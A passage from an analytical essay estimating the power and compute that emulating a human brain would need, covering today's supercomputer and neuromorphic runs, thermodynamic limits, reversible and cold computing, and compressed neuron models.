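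| 10^25 | Small-molecule chemistry as well | 10 TW | 24 TW | 160 TW | 12,000 TW |

A share of 40% is typical of well-run AI training, but no brain simulation has come close to it. The KAIROS figure needs no such adjustment because it was measured in a benchmark.

For scale, a large nuclear reactor produces about a gigawatt of electricity, and humanity's total energy use is about 20 terawatts. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world's installed AI chips are equivalent to more than 15 million H100s. At full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, that is about 1.5 × 10^22 operations per second. Emulating one person at the level of detailed electrophysiology would occupy two thirds of these chips, even if the software wasted no operations.

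### Why the arithmetic units sit idle

CerebroSim reaches only 1% of peak because of the kind of work it does, not because it is badly written. LineShine gets around 80% of its peak on the standard benchmark, according to Jon Peddie Research's *China's LineShine tops the TOP500 and it did it without GPUs* (2026). That benchmark reuses each number many times once the processor has fetched it. Simulating a brain is much more like another benchmark, HPCG, which spends most of its time fetching scattered numbers from memory and does little with them. LineShine's HPCG score of 22 × 10^15 operations per second is the best in the world, according to TOP500 (2026), but it is only 1% of the machine's score on the standard benchmark.

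An emulation would need far more chips to store its synapses than to do its arithmetic. If each synapse needs four 32-bit numbers (for its target, strength, delay and current state), or 16 bytes, then 170 trillion synapses fill 2.7 petabytes. One recent AI chip with 288 gigabytes of fast memory could more or less handle the arithmetic for the crudest event-driven brain (2 × 10^15 operations per second), but holding the synapses would take about 9,400 such chips. If each chip drew only 150 watts while mostly idle, together they would use 1.4 megawatts. An emulation on this kind of hardware therefore could not run on the 1 kilowatt in the table's first row, however good the software.

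Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch its data, is a separate limit. An H100 can do about 20 ordinary operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. Delivering an impulse to a simple synapse takes perhaps 10 operations on 16 bytes, less than one per byte. The arithmetic units would therefore be busy at most 3% of the time, and less in practice, because the data for the neurons an impulse reaches is scattered across memory.

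Fetching data from fast memory also takes energy, roughly 4 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit. If every synapse receives one impulse a second and the computer fetches 16 bytes each time, moving the data would draw about 90 kilowatts, compared with 2 kilowatts for the arithmetic.

Links between chips are slower still. JUPITER's paired processors and graphics chips exchange 900 gigabytes a second, according to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026), while each network adapter carries 200 gigabits, or 25 gigabytes, a second. A brain is hard to split across such a network because its messages are tiny and go to many destinations. In CerebroSim the average message was 357 bytes, and each process (a program running on part of a node) sent messages to about 19,000 others. Network links usually need packets of several kilobytes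 to reach full speed. Feng and colleagues calculate that messages this small, sent one at a time, would use about 4.4% of a link's capacity.

CerebroSim hides some of this communication time by using delays in the brain itself. An impulse takes several milliseconds to cross from one region to another, so the program can bundle impulses heading the same way and send them early, while the processors work on something else. This made the whole application 59 to 262% faster than with standard communication methods. But when Feng and colleagues increased the number of nodes from 9,216 to 18,432 in a simulation of half a brain, efficiency fell to 71% because the computation had become too short to hide the communication. Any attempt to reach real time by adding more nodes will run into the same problem.

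Newer chips have worsened the imbalance. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak computing speed has grown about 3-fold, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, that compounds to about 59,000-fold, 110-fold and 29-fold. Memory capacity has lagged too. El Capitan has 42,400 times the computing speed of Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004, but only 540 times the memory. Brain simulations therefore improve far less with each new generation of hardware than peak computing speed does.

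Event-driven simulation reduces both data traffic and arithmetic. It doesn't reduce the memory required, because silent synapses still have to be stored.

### What large simulations have used

Both human-scale simulations so far saved memory by not storing individual synapses. The first, a Fudan University model that Wenlian Lu and colleagues published in 2024, simulated 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics chips. Assuming a typical 300 watts per chip, which is a guess, the chips would have drawn about 4 megawatts.

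CerebroSim generates its synapses from a random formula and recalculates them whenever an impulse arrives. In tests on a small part of the brain, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 22% of what an ordinary layout needed. The method works because the model's synapses are drawn at random from a statistical pattern and never change. A person's synapses do change, and they aren't random draws. Someone's memories presumably lie in which connections are strong and which are weak, and no short formula could regenerate them, so an upload would have to store every synapse.

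The useful measure for comparing runs is energy per simulated second, which is the machine's power multiplied by the time it takes to simulate one second. A machine that draws 10 kilowatts and takes 15 seconds to simulate one second uses 150 kilojoules per simulated second. At the same efficiency, running in real time would draw 150 kilowatts.

The core of the CerebroSim run took about 2,900 seconds, so the processors used roughly 75 billion joules. Feng and colleagues don't say how much brain time it simulated. If it was ten seconds, the processors used about 7.5 billion joules per simulated second.

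Smaller simulations allow a fuller estimate of power. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, simulated the vision-related areas of a macaque's cortex with 4.13 million simple neurons and 24.2 billion synapses. The model ran on 32 Nvidia V100 chips, about 15 times slower than real time. The chips draw up to 300 watts each, or 9.6 kilowatts in total.

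The mouse cortex simulation on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer is far more detailed. Dueweke (2025), writing for the Allen Institute, describes a model of 86 connected brain regions that reproduces each neuron's branching shape and divides it into many compartments with their own ion flows. The model had about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses and ran on 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes. Fugaku draws about 30 megawatts at full load, so those nodes would draw about 27 megawatts. The simulation reportedly took about 32 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity.

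The table also includes an earlier run by the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to reconstruct the mouse brain in biological detail. The last column scales each result up to 86 billion neurons.

| Run | Level of detail | Power | Times slower than real time | Joules per simulated second | Human brain in real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque visual cortex, 4.13 million neurons | Simple neurons | About 10 kW | 15 | 1.4 × 10^5 | 3 GW |
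| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 9 million neurons | Many compartments | About 27 MW | About 32 | 9 × 10^8 | 8 TW |
| Blue Brain cortical circuit, 10 million neurons | Many compartments and more biology | 270 kW | About 30,000 | 7.8 × 10^9 | 67 TW |

These extrapolations are rough and probably too high. They treat every human neuron as a cortical one, although most are small cells in the cerebellum with a few short dendrites. Scaling the macaque result by the number of synapses gives 1 gigawatt instead of 3.

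Even so, 1 gigawatt is a lot for simple neurons. An event-driven count for such a brain gives 2 × 10^15 operations per second, which would take about 2.5 megawatts at CerebroSim's efficiency. The 1 gigawatt implied by the macaque run is 400 times that. Some of the difference arises because the run used V100s, which date from 2017, and shorter time steps than the count assumes. The rest is mostly work that operation counts leave out, such as sorting impulses, looking up their targets and waiting for other chips. Golosio and colleagues call communication between nodes the main bottleneck in simulations of this type.

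The Fugaku run fits the theoretical counts better. It sustained an estimated 7.31 × 10^15 operations per second, about 2% of those nodes' speed on the standard benchmark. Each second of brain time took 32 seconds to simulate, which works out to 2.3 × 10^17 operations, or 26 billion per neuron. At that rate, simulating 86 billion neurons in real time would take about 2 × 10^21 operations per second, close to Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for electrophysiology. The table's figures of several terawatts for that level of detail are therefore realistic for present methods. Simulations of detailed neurons require more arithmetic than those of simple ones, but they don't seem to use the hardware much more efficiently.

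None of these groups was trying to minimise energy, and software written to do so might use a tenth or a hundredth as much. But no published simulation supports the idea that a human emulation could run in real time today on a few kilowatts.

### The claim that a brain needs 2.7 gigawatts

Articles about AI and energy often report that simulating a human brain would take 2.7 billion watts, while the real one makes do with 12 or 20. The figure comes from Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, who derived it from the Blue Brain run:

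1. Simulating 10 million cortical neurons took 270 kilowatts.
2. A mouse brain, at 100 million neurons, would take ten times as much, or 2.7 megawatts.
3. A human brain has a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse brain, so it would take 2.7 gigawatts.

The 2.7-gigawatt figure does not account for speed. The Blue Brain machine needed more than eight hours to simulate one second, and the 2.7-gigawatt machine would be just as slow. To run in real time at the same efficiency, it would draw about 78 terawatts, nearly four times humanity's total energy use.

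Stiefel and Coggan account for the simulation's slowness. Their figure of 7.7 × 10^13 joules for one second of human thought includes it, and they later multiply the brain's efficiency advantage by 30,000 to correct for it. People repeat the uncorrected number, however. The correction also starts from a mistake, because they say the brain is 9 × 10^8 times as efficient as the computer before allowing for time, but 2.7 gigawatts divided by 12 watts is 2.2 × 10^8.

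Other assumptions push the estimate up. The Blue Brain machine performed about 5 × 10^9 operations per joule, and KAIROS performs over 13 times as many. The human cortex also has about 16 billion neurons, rather than the 100 billion assumed. Correcting for both lowers the estimate from 78 terawatts to about 0.9, if the small cells of the cerebellum add little.

Stiefel and Coggan's energy calculation takes the amount of detail as given, so it can't show whether an emulation needs as much detail as Blue Brain uses. They think an emulation needs at least as much computation as the brain's full complexity implies, and that highly simplified neurons "will certainly not suffice". But they allow that leaving out precise biological detail might reduce the requirement by a factor of a thousand.

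So 2.7 gigawatts is far too low for a real-time simulation with that much biological detail on that machine, and could easily be too high for a simpler emulation with good software. It is close to the 1.2 gigawatts that a moderately detailed emulation would draw at CerebroSim's efficiency, but only by coincidence.

Stiefel and Coggan use the estimate to argue that superintelligent AI is very unlikely on present hardware. That doesn't follow even if the estimate is right. Anders Sandberg pointed out years earlier, in *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016), that an AI designed from scratch may need far less energy than an emulation, because it can work with higher-level representations without simulating billions of neural firings.

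Popular Science's *How Much Power Does The Human Brain Require To Operate?* (2009) reported an estimate by Kwabena Boahen, a computer scientist at Stanford, that a robot with a processor as smart as a human brain would need at least 10 megawatts. The most efficient supercomputers have since become about a hundred times as energy-efficient at 64-bit arithmetic. That improvement alone would reduce Boahen's 10 megawatts to about 100 kilowatts.

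### Chips that imitate neurons

Neuromorphic chips address the memory problem by storing each synapse next to the circuits that use it. Those circuits do almost nothing until an impulse arrives. Boahen was promoting a neuromorphic machine called Neurogrid.

The largest one whose details Zanichelli and colleagues give is Intel's Hala Point, which Intel delivered to Sandia National Laboratories in the United States in 2024. It has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses and draws at most 2,600 watts. There are two obvious ways to scale it up to a human brain:

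- by neurons: 86 billion ÷ 1.15 billion ≈ 75 machines, or about 190 kilowatts
- by synapses: 170 trillion ÷ 128 billion ≈ 1,330 machines, or about 3.5 megawatts

The estimate based on synapses is 18 times the one based on neurons because Hala Point has only 111 synapses per neuron, while a human brain has about 2,000. Seventy-five Hala Points would have enough neurons but fewer than 6% of the connections. The synapse-based estimate is the right one because an emulation can leave spare neurons switched off but needs all its connections. Sandberg and Bostrom's higher synapse count would raise that estimate to 20 megawatts.

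Hala Point can also run up to 20 times faster than a brain, according to Intel. At that speed it uses only 130 joules per simulated second. Scaled up to the brain's number of synapses, this is about 170 kilojoules per simulated second, or 170 kilowatts for an emulation running at normal speed. To get this saving at normal speed, each machine would have to simulate 20 different parts of the brain in turn, loading each part's synapses from external memory and writing them back, which would create the memory traffic that the design is meant to avoid.

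IBM's TrueNorth chip, from 2014, has 1 million neurons and 256 million synapses and draws about 0.07 watts. Matching the human brain's synapse count would take 660,000 chips drawing 46 kilowatts, less than any other machine here. But TrueNorth's synapses are very simple. Each neuron can receive only 256 inputs, which share just four connection strengths, and no learning happens on the chip. The 46 kilowatts also excludes the power that links between chips would use.

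Comparing Hala Point with TrueNorth gives some idea of how much more power better synapses need. Hala Point's synapses can hold graded strengths and change with experience, and it draws about 75 times as much power per synapse as TrueNorth. However, Hala Point's figure is the maximum for a complete system, while TrueNorth's is for the chip alone while running.

Both machines are most efficient when they simulate simple neurons that need no computation between impulses. Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, which account for most of the arithmetic in a moderately detailed emulation with event-driven synapses, must be updated constantly. Neuromorphic chips therefore save the most power on the crudest emulations, and the 3.5-megawatt figure is for one of those.

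## How cheap physics allows computation to become

An AI that had surpassed human engineering could build more efficient chips than those of 2026, so an emulation could eventually need far less than the megawatts it needs today. Physics sets a minimum energy use for ordinary computing, because erasing information always gives off some heat. That minimum is low enough for a moderately detailed emulation to run on about 10 watts. A very detailed one would use more power than a human body even at the minimum, unless the computer could avoid most of the erasing.

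### The least energy that can erase a bit

Picture a bit as a box that holds one gas particle. If the particle is in the left half the bit is 0, and if it is in the right half the bit is 1. Erasing the bit means making it 0 whatever it was before, and pushing a piston in from the right until the particle has only the left half to move in will do that. The particle keeps bouncing off the piston and pushes back with an average pressure of kT ÷ V. Here V is the volume, T is the temperature in kelvins, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Adding up the work from the full volume to half of it gives:

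work = kT × ln(V ÷ ½V) = kT ln 2

The particle's temperature hasn't changed, so it has no more energy than before, and all the work leaves the box as heat. At 300 kelvins (27 °C), the heat is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1961 that no computer design can avoid a physical limit on erasing information. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to gain at least as much disorder as the bit loses. Computers erase information constantly. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) gives the example of a computer that adds 2 and 2 and keeps only the 4, which leaves no record of whether the inputs were 2 and 2 or 1 and 3.

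The energy per arithmetic operation depends on how many bits each operation erases. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that a simple 16-bit multiplier has about 4,800 transistors, and ordinary circuits overwrite old values as they work. A few thousand erasures per operation is therefore a reasonable assumption. With 3,500, an operation takes 3,500 × 2.9 × 10^-21 ≈ 10^-17 joules. The computer then performs 10^17 operations per joule, 100,000 times as many as a good AI server in 2026. At that efficiency, the four levels of computing would draw:

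- 10^15 operations per second (a program with a brain's abilities, or a very crude emulation): 0.01 watts
- 10^18 (moderately detailed neurons): 10 watts
- 10^22 (detailed electrophysiology): 100 kilowatts
- 10^25 (small-molecule chemistry as well): 100 megawatts

A 100-watt body uses 10,000 times as much power as an emulation at the first level and 10 times as much at the second, but an emulation uses a thousand times as much as the body at the third level and a million times as much at the fourth. Even on nearly perfect conventional hardware, then, whether an emulation saves energy depends on how much biology it has to include. Using 10^21 operations for electrophysiology, the figure that Sandberg and Bostrom's own inputs give, lowers the power needed at the third level to 10 kilowatts, which is still a hundred times what a body uses.

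The few thousand erasures are an assumption about circuits, and physics would allow fewer. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, an essay discussed below, points out that multiplying two 8-bit numbers requires erasing at most the 16 input bits. By the same reasoning, a 16-bit operation needs at most 32 erasures, which would reduce the power for electrophysiology to about 900 watts, or 90 with the lower count. But a circuit can erase so few bits only by undoing its intermediate steps instead of overwriting them, which makes it partly reversible.

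### How far ordinary chips can improve

Nearly all processors use a type of transistor circuit called CMOS. Ho and colleagues estimated the highest efficiency CMOS chips could reach by adding up two kinds of energy use.

Part of a chip's energy goes to switching transistors. A transistor needs perhaps 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum to hold a bit reliably, and ordinary chips lose that energy as heat at every switch. Allowing for extra uncertainty, Ho and colleagues assume 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules per switch and 30 to 3,000 switches per operation on 4-bit numbers.

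The other cost is charging the wires between transistors:

energy = capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²

Chipmakers have hardly reduced the capacitance of a metre of wire in 15 years. Voltage has more room to fall, from about 0.7 volts today to perhaps 0.1, below which too much current leaks through switched-off transistors. As transistors shrink, the average wire could also shorten to about 12 nanometres.

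Combining the ranges gives a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule at 4-bit precision. A 16-bit multiplication takes about 16 times as much circuitry, so the 16-bit equivalent is 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule. That is about 200 times the rating of Nvidia's H100 and about 1/350 of the 10^17 in the Landauer calculation. The estimate is uncertain by a factor of five in either direction (one standard deviation).

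The estimate by Ho and colleagues also covers only one family of chips. It leaves out reversible circuits, analog circuits, optical links, carbon nanotubes, and designs that do arithmetic inside the memory. An AI could use any of these if they worked, so the estimate is better read as the limit of the current approach.

### When an emulation would match a body

The energy efficiency of leading AI chips has grown by about 40% a year, doubling every two years, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Epoch AI's topic page *AI energy use* still gives roughly the same rate in 2026.

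The break-even efficiency is the number of operations per joule at which a substitute draws the same power as the person. For a 100-watt body, it is the operations per second divided by 100. The time to get there is:

years = ln(break-even efficiency ÷ current efficiency) ÷ ln 1.4

The table starts from 10^12 operations per joule at the end of 2026 and assumes full use of the hardware.

| Operations per second | Break-even efficiency (operations per joule) | Date at 40% a year | Power at Ho and colleagues' chip limit |
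|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 10^13 | 2033 | 3.4 W |
| 10^18 | 10^16 | 2054 | 3.4 kW |
| 10^22 | 10^20 | 2081 | 34 MW |
| 10^25 | 10^23 | 2102 | 34 GW |

Only the first date is believable as a forecast for ordinary chips. The trend would reach the chip limit in about 2043, or in 2038 if it starts from the H100's rating in 2022. Moving the limit by one standard deviation shifts either date by about five years. An emulation with moderately detailed neurons needs chips 34 times more efficient than that limit, which is a little over two standard deviations above the central estimate. The last two dates would also require chips to pass Landauer's limit. At 10^20 operations per joule and room temperature, a computer can erase only three bits per operation.

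The trend could also slow well before the limit. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for graphics chips at 32-bit precision, which would move the second date from 2054 to 2062. Lee (2026) reports in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* that IBM announced a chip technology in June 2026 with up to 70% better energy efficiency than the 2-nanometre one it presented in 2021. Over five years, that is only about 11% a year. Better transistors alone would not sustain the 40% annual improvement, so most of it presumably has to come from specialised circuits and better system design, which can't keep improving efficiency forever.

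Assuming full use of the hardware is generous too. If emulations still had CerebroSim's thousandfold inefficiency when chips reached their limit, even the crudest would draw 3.4 kilowatts. An imitation that ran like today's AI models would lose much less efficiency, because chips handle those models' arithmetic well.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer's minimum would not apply to a computer that never erased anything. Landauer considered such a machine but gave up on the idea because it would have to record every step and would soon run out of memory. In 1973, his IBM colleague Charles Bennett showed that the computer could avoid this problem by running a calculation forward, copying the answer, and then running the calculation backward to undo the steps and clear the records. This takes twice as long, though Bennett later showed that a little extra memory greatly reduces the delay.

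The possible saving for a detailed emulation is enormous. Take electrophysiology with 10^15 compartments and 10,000 updates a second. A Hodgkin-Huxley compartment has four changing numbers, one for the voltage and three for the ion channels, or 128 bits if each number has 32. Suppose the computer works out the new numbers reversibly, undoes all the intermediate steps, and erases only the old numbers. It then erases:

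10^15 × 128 × 10,000 ≈ 1.3 × 10^21 bits per second

At Landauer's limit, that takes less than 4 watts, compared with 10 to 100 kilowatts for a computer that erases thousands of bits per operation. The same method would cut the power needed at the chemical level, with 100 chemicals in each of 10^16 compartments, from 100 megawatts to about 900 watts.

Those figures are for a computer that runs extremely slowly. Changing the voltage in a wire heats the wire, and a faster change gives off more heat. Hannah Earley, then at the University of Cambridge, worked out the relationship between speed and heat for reversible computers in 2022. She told the physics website FirstPrinciples that halving a chip's clock speed cuts its power use to a quarter, so twice as many chips at half the speed do the same work with half the power. By the same rule, a thousand times as many chips at a thousandth of the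 speed would use a thousandth of the power.

Brain emulation is well suited to this trade because the brain does so much in parallel. At Sandberg and Bostrom's rate for electrophysiology, a circuit running at one megahertz, around a thousandth of a normal clock speed, could simulate one compartment in real time. But the emulation would need 10^15 of these circuits, or nearly two billion chips with as much arithmetic capacity as an H100, so the trade might not be worthwhile for an AI that was short of matter.

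Reversible chips are at a very early stage. Earley co-founded Vaire Computing, a London company whose test chip, Ice River, used around 30% less energy in August 2025 than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Ordinary AI hardware improves by about that much in a year. But Vaire's Michael Frank considers Ice River the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-chip power supply that recovers energy. Its logic consists of simple adders and shift registers, which Earley described in eeNews Europe's *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit* as deliberately unoptimised. The company's silicon was still a proof of concept in April 2026, according to Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*.

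Vaire Computing says it has a "deep belief that all computation will be reversible in 15 years". Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) records Wolpert's view that statistical physicists pay little attention to reversible computing because they consider it a non-starter. Neither is strong evidence about what an AI could build, because Vaire has a product to sell and Wolpert's remark is partly about what physicists find worth studying. No known law of physics forbids large reversible computers, but nobody has built a useful one, and without them the most detailed emulations can't use less energy than a biological body.

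### Computing in the cold

Landauer's limit is proportional to temperature, so a computer at 4 kelvins could in principle erase a bit with 1/75 of the energy needed at 300 kelvins. On Earth this saves no energy, because a refrigerator has to pump the heat out to the warmer surroundings. Even a perfect refrigerator uses 74 joules of work for every joule it removes at 4 kelvins, so the total energy is the same as at room temperature.

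*Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit* (Fridman, Keren and colleagues, 2026) studies a bit stored in a tiny magnetic whirlpool in a superconductor. According to *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, 2026), the bit can flip using about five times the Landauer limit at −269 °C, but refrigeration removes much of its claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips. Large helium refrigerators use around 250 watts to remove one watt of heat at that temperature. Including that refrigeration, each flip would use about 17 times the room-temperature limit, still thousands of times less energy than a transistor circuit uses today. However, the device is a single bit of memory, without the logic and wiring of a computer.

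A computer in deep space could cool itself by radiating heat. Running it colder would require a much larger radiator, because a surface at a tenth of the temperature gives off only a ten-thousandth of the heat. An emulation that drew 100 kilowatts at 300 kelvins would need a radiator of about 220 square metres. At 30 kelvins, it would draw 10 kilowatts and need about 220,000 square metres. Each tenfold saving in energy therefore requires a thousandfold increase in radiator area.

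In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) proposed that a civilisation could do more computing with its energy by waiting for the universe to cool. Even a reversible computer has to erase some bits to correct errors, and erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures. The background radiation that fills space is now at about 3 kelvins, and the expansion of the universe will cool it to around 10^-30 kelvins in about 1.4 trillion years. A civilisation that saved its energy until then could therefore do up to 10^30 times as much computing with it. Sandberg et al. offered this as a reason why nobody has seen any aliens, who might all be dormant until the universe is colder.

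If this were right, the energy gap between emulations and biological humans would be wider than anything in the table. A stored emulation could wait a trillion years and then run on almost no energy, while a living person has to eat now and would need just as much food in a colder universe.

Robin Hanson, the physicist Jess Riedel and Bennett, who invented the run-it-backward method, disputed the proposal in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019). They argue that erasing bits uses up order, not energy. A hot object next to a cold one is orderly. An engine running between them can power the erasing and put the disorder from the bits into the cold object, until both reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends only on how far the two objects are from equilibrium, not on the temperature of deep space.

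The present universe is full of matter far from equilibrium, so Bennett and colleagues conclude that waiting gains nothing until a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has used up the order in it. Their argument seems right, and Sandberg and colleagues reach the opposite result only by treating stored energy as able to do work but not to absorb disorder. Cold radiators are still useful in the meantime, because dumping heat at 300 kelvins into a 3-kelvin sky wastes order that a better machine would use.

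### How close the brain already is

If brains were already about as efficient as any computer could be, an emulation doing the same work would draw around 20 watts. It would save only the energy used by the rest of the body, for an upkeep ratio of about 5. If brains were a million times less efficient than the physical limit, as Yudkowsky has claimed, an emulation might run on 20 millionths of a watt, and the ratio would be 5 million.

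How close the brain comes to the limits of efficiency depends on what counts as its work. Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 operations per second, on 20 watts, works out to 5 × 10^13 operations per joule. That is 36 times the H100's rating and about a sixth of the limit for ordinary chips. Anyone who expects computers to stay conventional could fairly call the brain's efficiency close to the best achievable.

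The brain looks much worse when its energy use per bit is compared with Landauer's limit. Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, separated the energy the cortex spends on computing from the energy it spends on sending signals over long distances, which is over 20 times as much. Even counting only computation, they estimate that a neuron uses 10^8 times the physical minimum energy per bit. Their other figures give a similar result. At 7 bits a second for each of 16 billion cortical neurons, 0.2 watts is 1.8 × 10^-12 joules per bit, or about 600 million times the limit at body temperature.

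A computer would erase far more bits while working out a neuron's output than the output contains, so this doesn't mean an engineer could cut energy use by a factor of 10^8. The finding that most of the cortex's energy goes on moving signals is more useful here. Chips and brain simulations also spend most of their energy on communication, so making only arithmetic more efficient would not reduce the larger share of a computer's energy use.

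Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI and brain hardware, argued in 2022 that the brain is near-optimal. He wrote that Landauer's minimum energy applies only to a bit too unreliable to use, and that a reliable bit takes up to 50 times as much. A synapse does something like an 8-bit multiplication with analog signals, which he estimated takes at least 6,000 electronvolts (about 10^-15 joules). He also treated a wire as a chain of nanometre-sized pieces, each of which uses energy to copy the bit from the one before, so sending a signal takes a minimum amount of energy per millimetre.

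*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* rejects all three points. A reliable bit needs a lot of energy to hold its state, but a well-designed device can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. A digital circuit could do the 8-bit multiplication using less than 0.32 electronvolts. Moving information has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

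Critics also found a counterexample to the rule about wires, reproduced in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*. A 100-metre coaxial cable carrying a one-watt signal loses 0.906 watts as heat and can carry about 160 billion bits a second. It therefore uses 0.06 femtojoules (quadrillionths of a joule) per bit per millimetre, compared with Cannell's supposed minimum of about 10. Steven Byrnes added that the whole length of a short wire on a chip changes voltage together, so no energy goes into copying the signal step by step along it. The contest's organiser, who had given a talk on Cannell's views, became much more sceptical of them.

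Cannell replied that he had meant only conventional computers, which dissipate the energy in each bit, and agreed that he should say so more carefully. Much of his case holds for those computers. It fits reasonably well with Ho and colleagues' limit, which also leaves chips only a few times better than a brain at 10^15 operations per second. But an AI with centuries to improve its hardware isn't limited to conventional computers. According to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain is anywhere near Landauer's limit, and mentions biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits.

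### Stiefel and Coggan's energy argument

Stiefel and Coggan used their 2.7-gigawatt figure for simulating a brain in a larger argument that superintelligent AI would need an impossible amount of power. A preprint version, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets it out as an equation:

power of a superintelligence = power of a brain × f × G × s

The estimate multiplies a brain's 12 watts by three factors: f, how many times less efficient computers are than brains; G, the number of people the AI has to outthink; and s, how far it has to surpass them. It uses 2.7 × 10^14 for f. It uses 8 million for G, assuming that 1% of humanity does the planning and spends 10% of its time on it, and 3 for s, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. The result is 7.8 × 10^22 watts, tens of billions of times the generating capacity of the United States.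 A more optimistic version, with one person to outthink and an emulation a thousand times as efficient as a detailed simulation, gives 10^13 watts, about eight times US capacity.

Stiefel and Coggan's value of f is wrong even by their own data. The Blue Brain simulation ran about 30,000 times slower than real time, but the preprint multiplies by 300,000. Correcting this and their mistaken starting figure of 9 × 10^8 lowers f to about 6.5 × 10^12. The pessimistic result is still absurdly high, but the optimistic one falls to about 230 gigawatts, a fifth of US capacity. With a 2026 supercomputer as efficient as KAIROS, the optimistic figure would be around 18 gigawatts. AI data centres worldwide had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

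Sandberg raised a bigger problem, which is that an AI may not need to simulate neurons. Stiefel and Coggan exclude such shortcuts from the start, and dismiss successes at chess, mazes and writing as too narrow to count. AI systems have since done far more on ordinary chips without simulating any cells. G and s also don't affect the cost of running one human.

f is also not a "hard limit", since it describes one program on one machine. The Blue Brain simulation, scaled up to a human brain in real time, takes about 4 × 10^23 operations per second. At 10^-17 joules per operation, it would draw about 4 megawatts, roughly 20 million times less than it would on the original computer. That is still 40,000 times the power used by the person it copies, so Stiefel and Coggan's figures are a much better argument against running people in full biological detail than against superintelligence.

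## Cheaper substitutes: less detail, simpler surroundings and slower running

Even with existing chips, an AI could reduce the compute and energy needed to run emulated humans by using simpler models of the brain, simplifying their simulated surroundings, or running them slowly. Some of these measures cut the requirement by a factor of a thousand or more. Each also discards something, and whether the loss matters depends on what the AI counts as a human.

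### Neurons compressed into small networks

Most of the arithmetic in a detailed neuron model computes the electrical state of hundreds of short pieces of dendrite, but the rest of the brain receives only the neuron's output impulses. A modeller can therefore record the detailed model's input and output impulses, train an artificial neural network to reproduce the relationship between them, and run the network instead.

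*Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*, Beniaguev's 2023 doctoral thesis, reprints a 2021 study in which Beniaguev, Segev and London trained a neural network to imitate a detailed simulation of one large cell from a rat's cortex. The training data covered more than 200 hours of simulated time on random input. The seven-layer network predicted very well whether the cell would fire in the next millisecond, given the previous 153 milliseconds of input. It also coped with clustered and synchronised inputs unlike any in its training data, and it ran about 2,000 times faster than the detailed simulation.

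Much of that speed probably came from the hardware. The network had around 10 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and using each one once per simulated millisecond takes 2 × 10^10 operations per simulated second. The mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku used 2.6 × 10^10 operations per neuron per simulated second, so the network may have saved hardly any arithmetic. But its arithmetic suits graphics chips, which Beniaguev gives as one of two reasons for the speedup. Beniaguev also describes the network's size as an upper bound on what the task requires.

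The bound turned out to be loose. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, matched the same cell to the same standard with 8,104 parameters. Their model first adds up the inputs on each stretch of dendrite, then combines the stretches in a nonlinear way and stores the result in about 20 internal variables that fade over time. It takes one step per millisecond. At two operations per parameter, that makes:

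8,104 × 2 × 1,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10^7 operations per second per neuron

At this rate, 86 billion neurons need about 1.4 × 10^18 operations per second. Scaling up the Fugaku run to a whole brain gives 2 × 10^21. Compression could therefore give an AI the firing behaviour of very detailed neurons with roughly the compute needed for moderately detailed ones, a reduction of about a thousandfold. It reduces memory much less. If every neuron has its own 8,104 parameters at two bytes each, the parameters fill 1.4 petabytes.

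Neurons of the same type might share most of their parameters. *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale* (Ghafourpour, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on detailed models of inhibitory neurons from the human cortex, using steady currents as input. A single network modeled 16 cells of the fast-firing type, with errors of about 2% in voltage and 19% in impulse counts. On two cells left out of training, the error in impulse counts rose to 53%, so a network trained on some cells of a type can't yet stand in for the others.

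The detailed models also have large errors. For the same type of cell, their impulse counts differed from recordings of the real neurons by 43%. Ghafourpour and colleagues suggest that improving the detailed models may matter as much as improving the copies of them.

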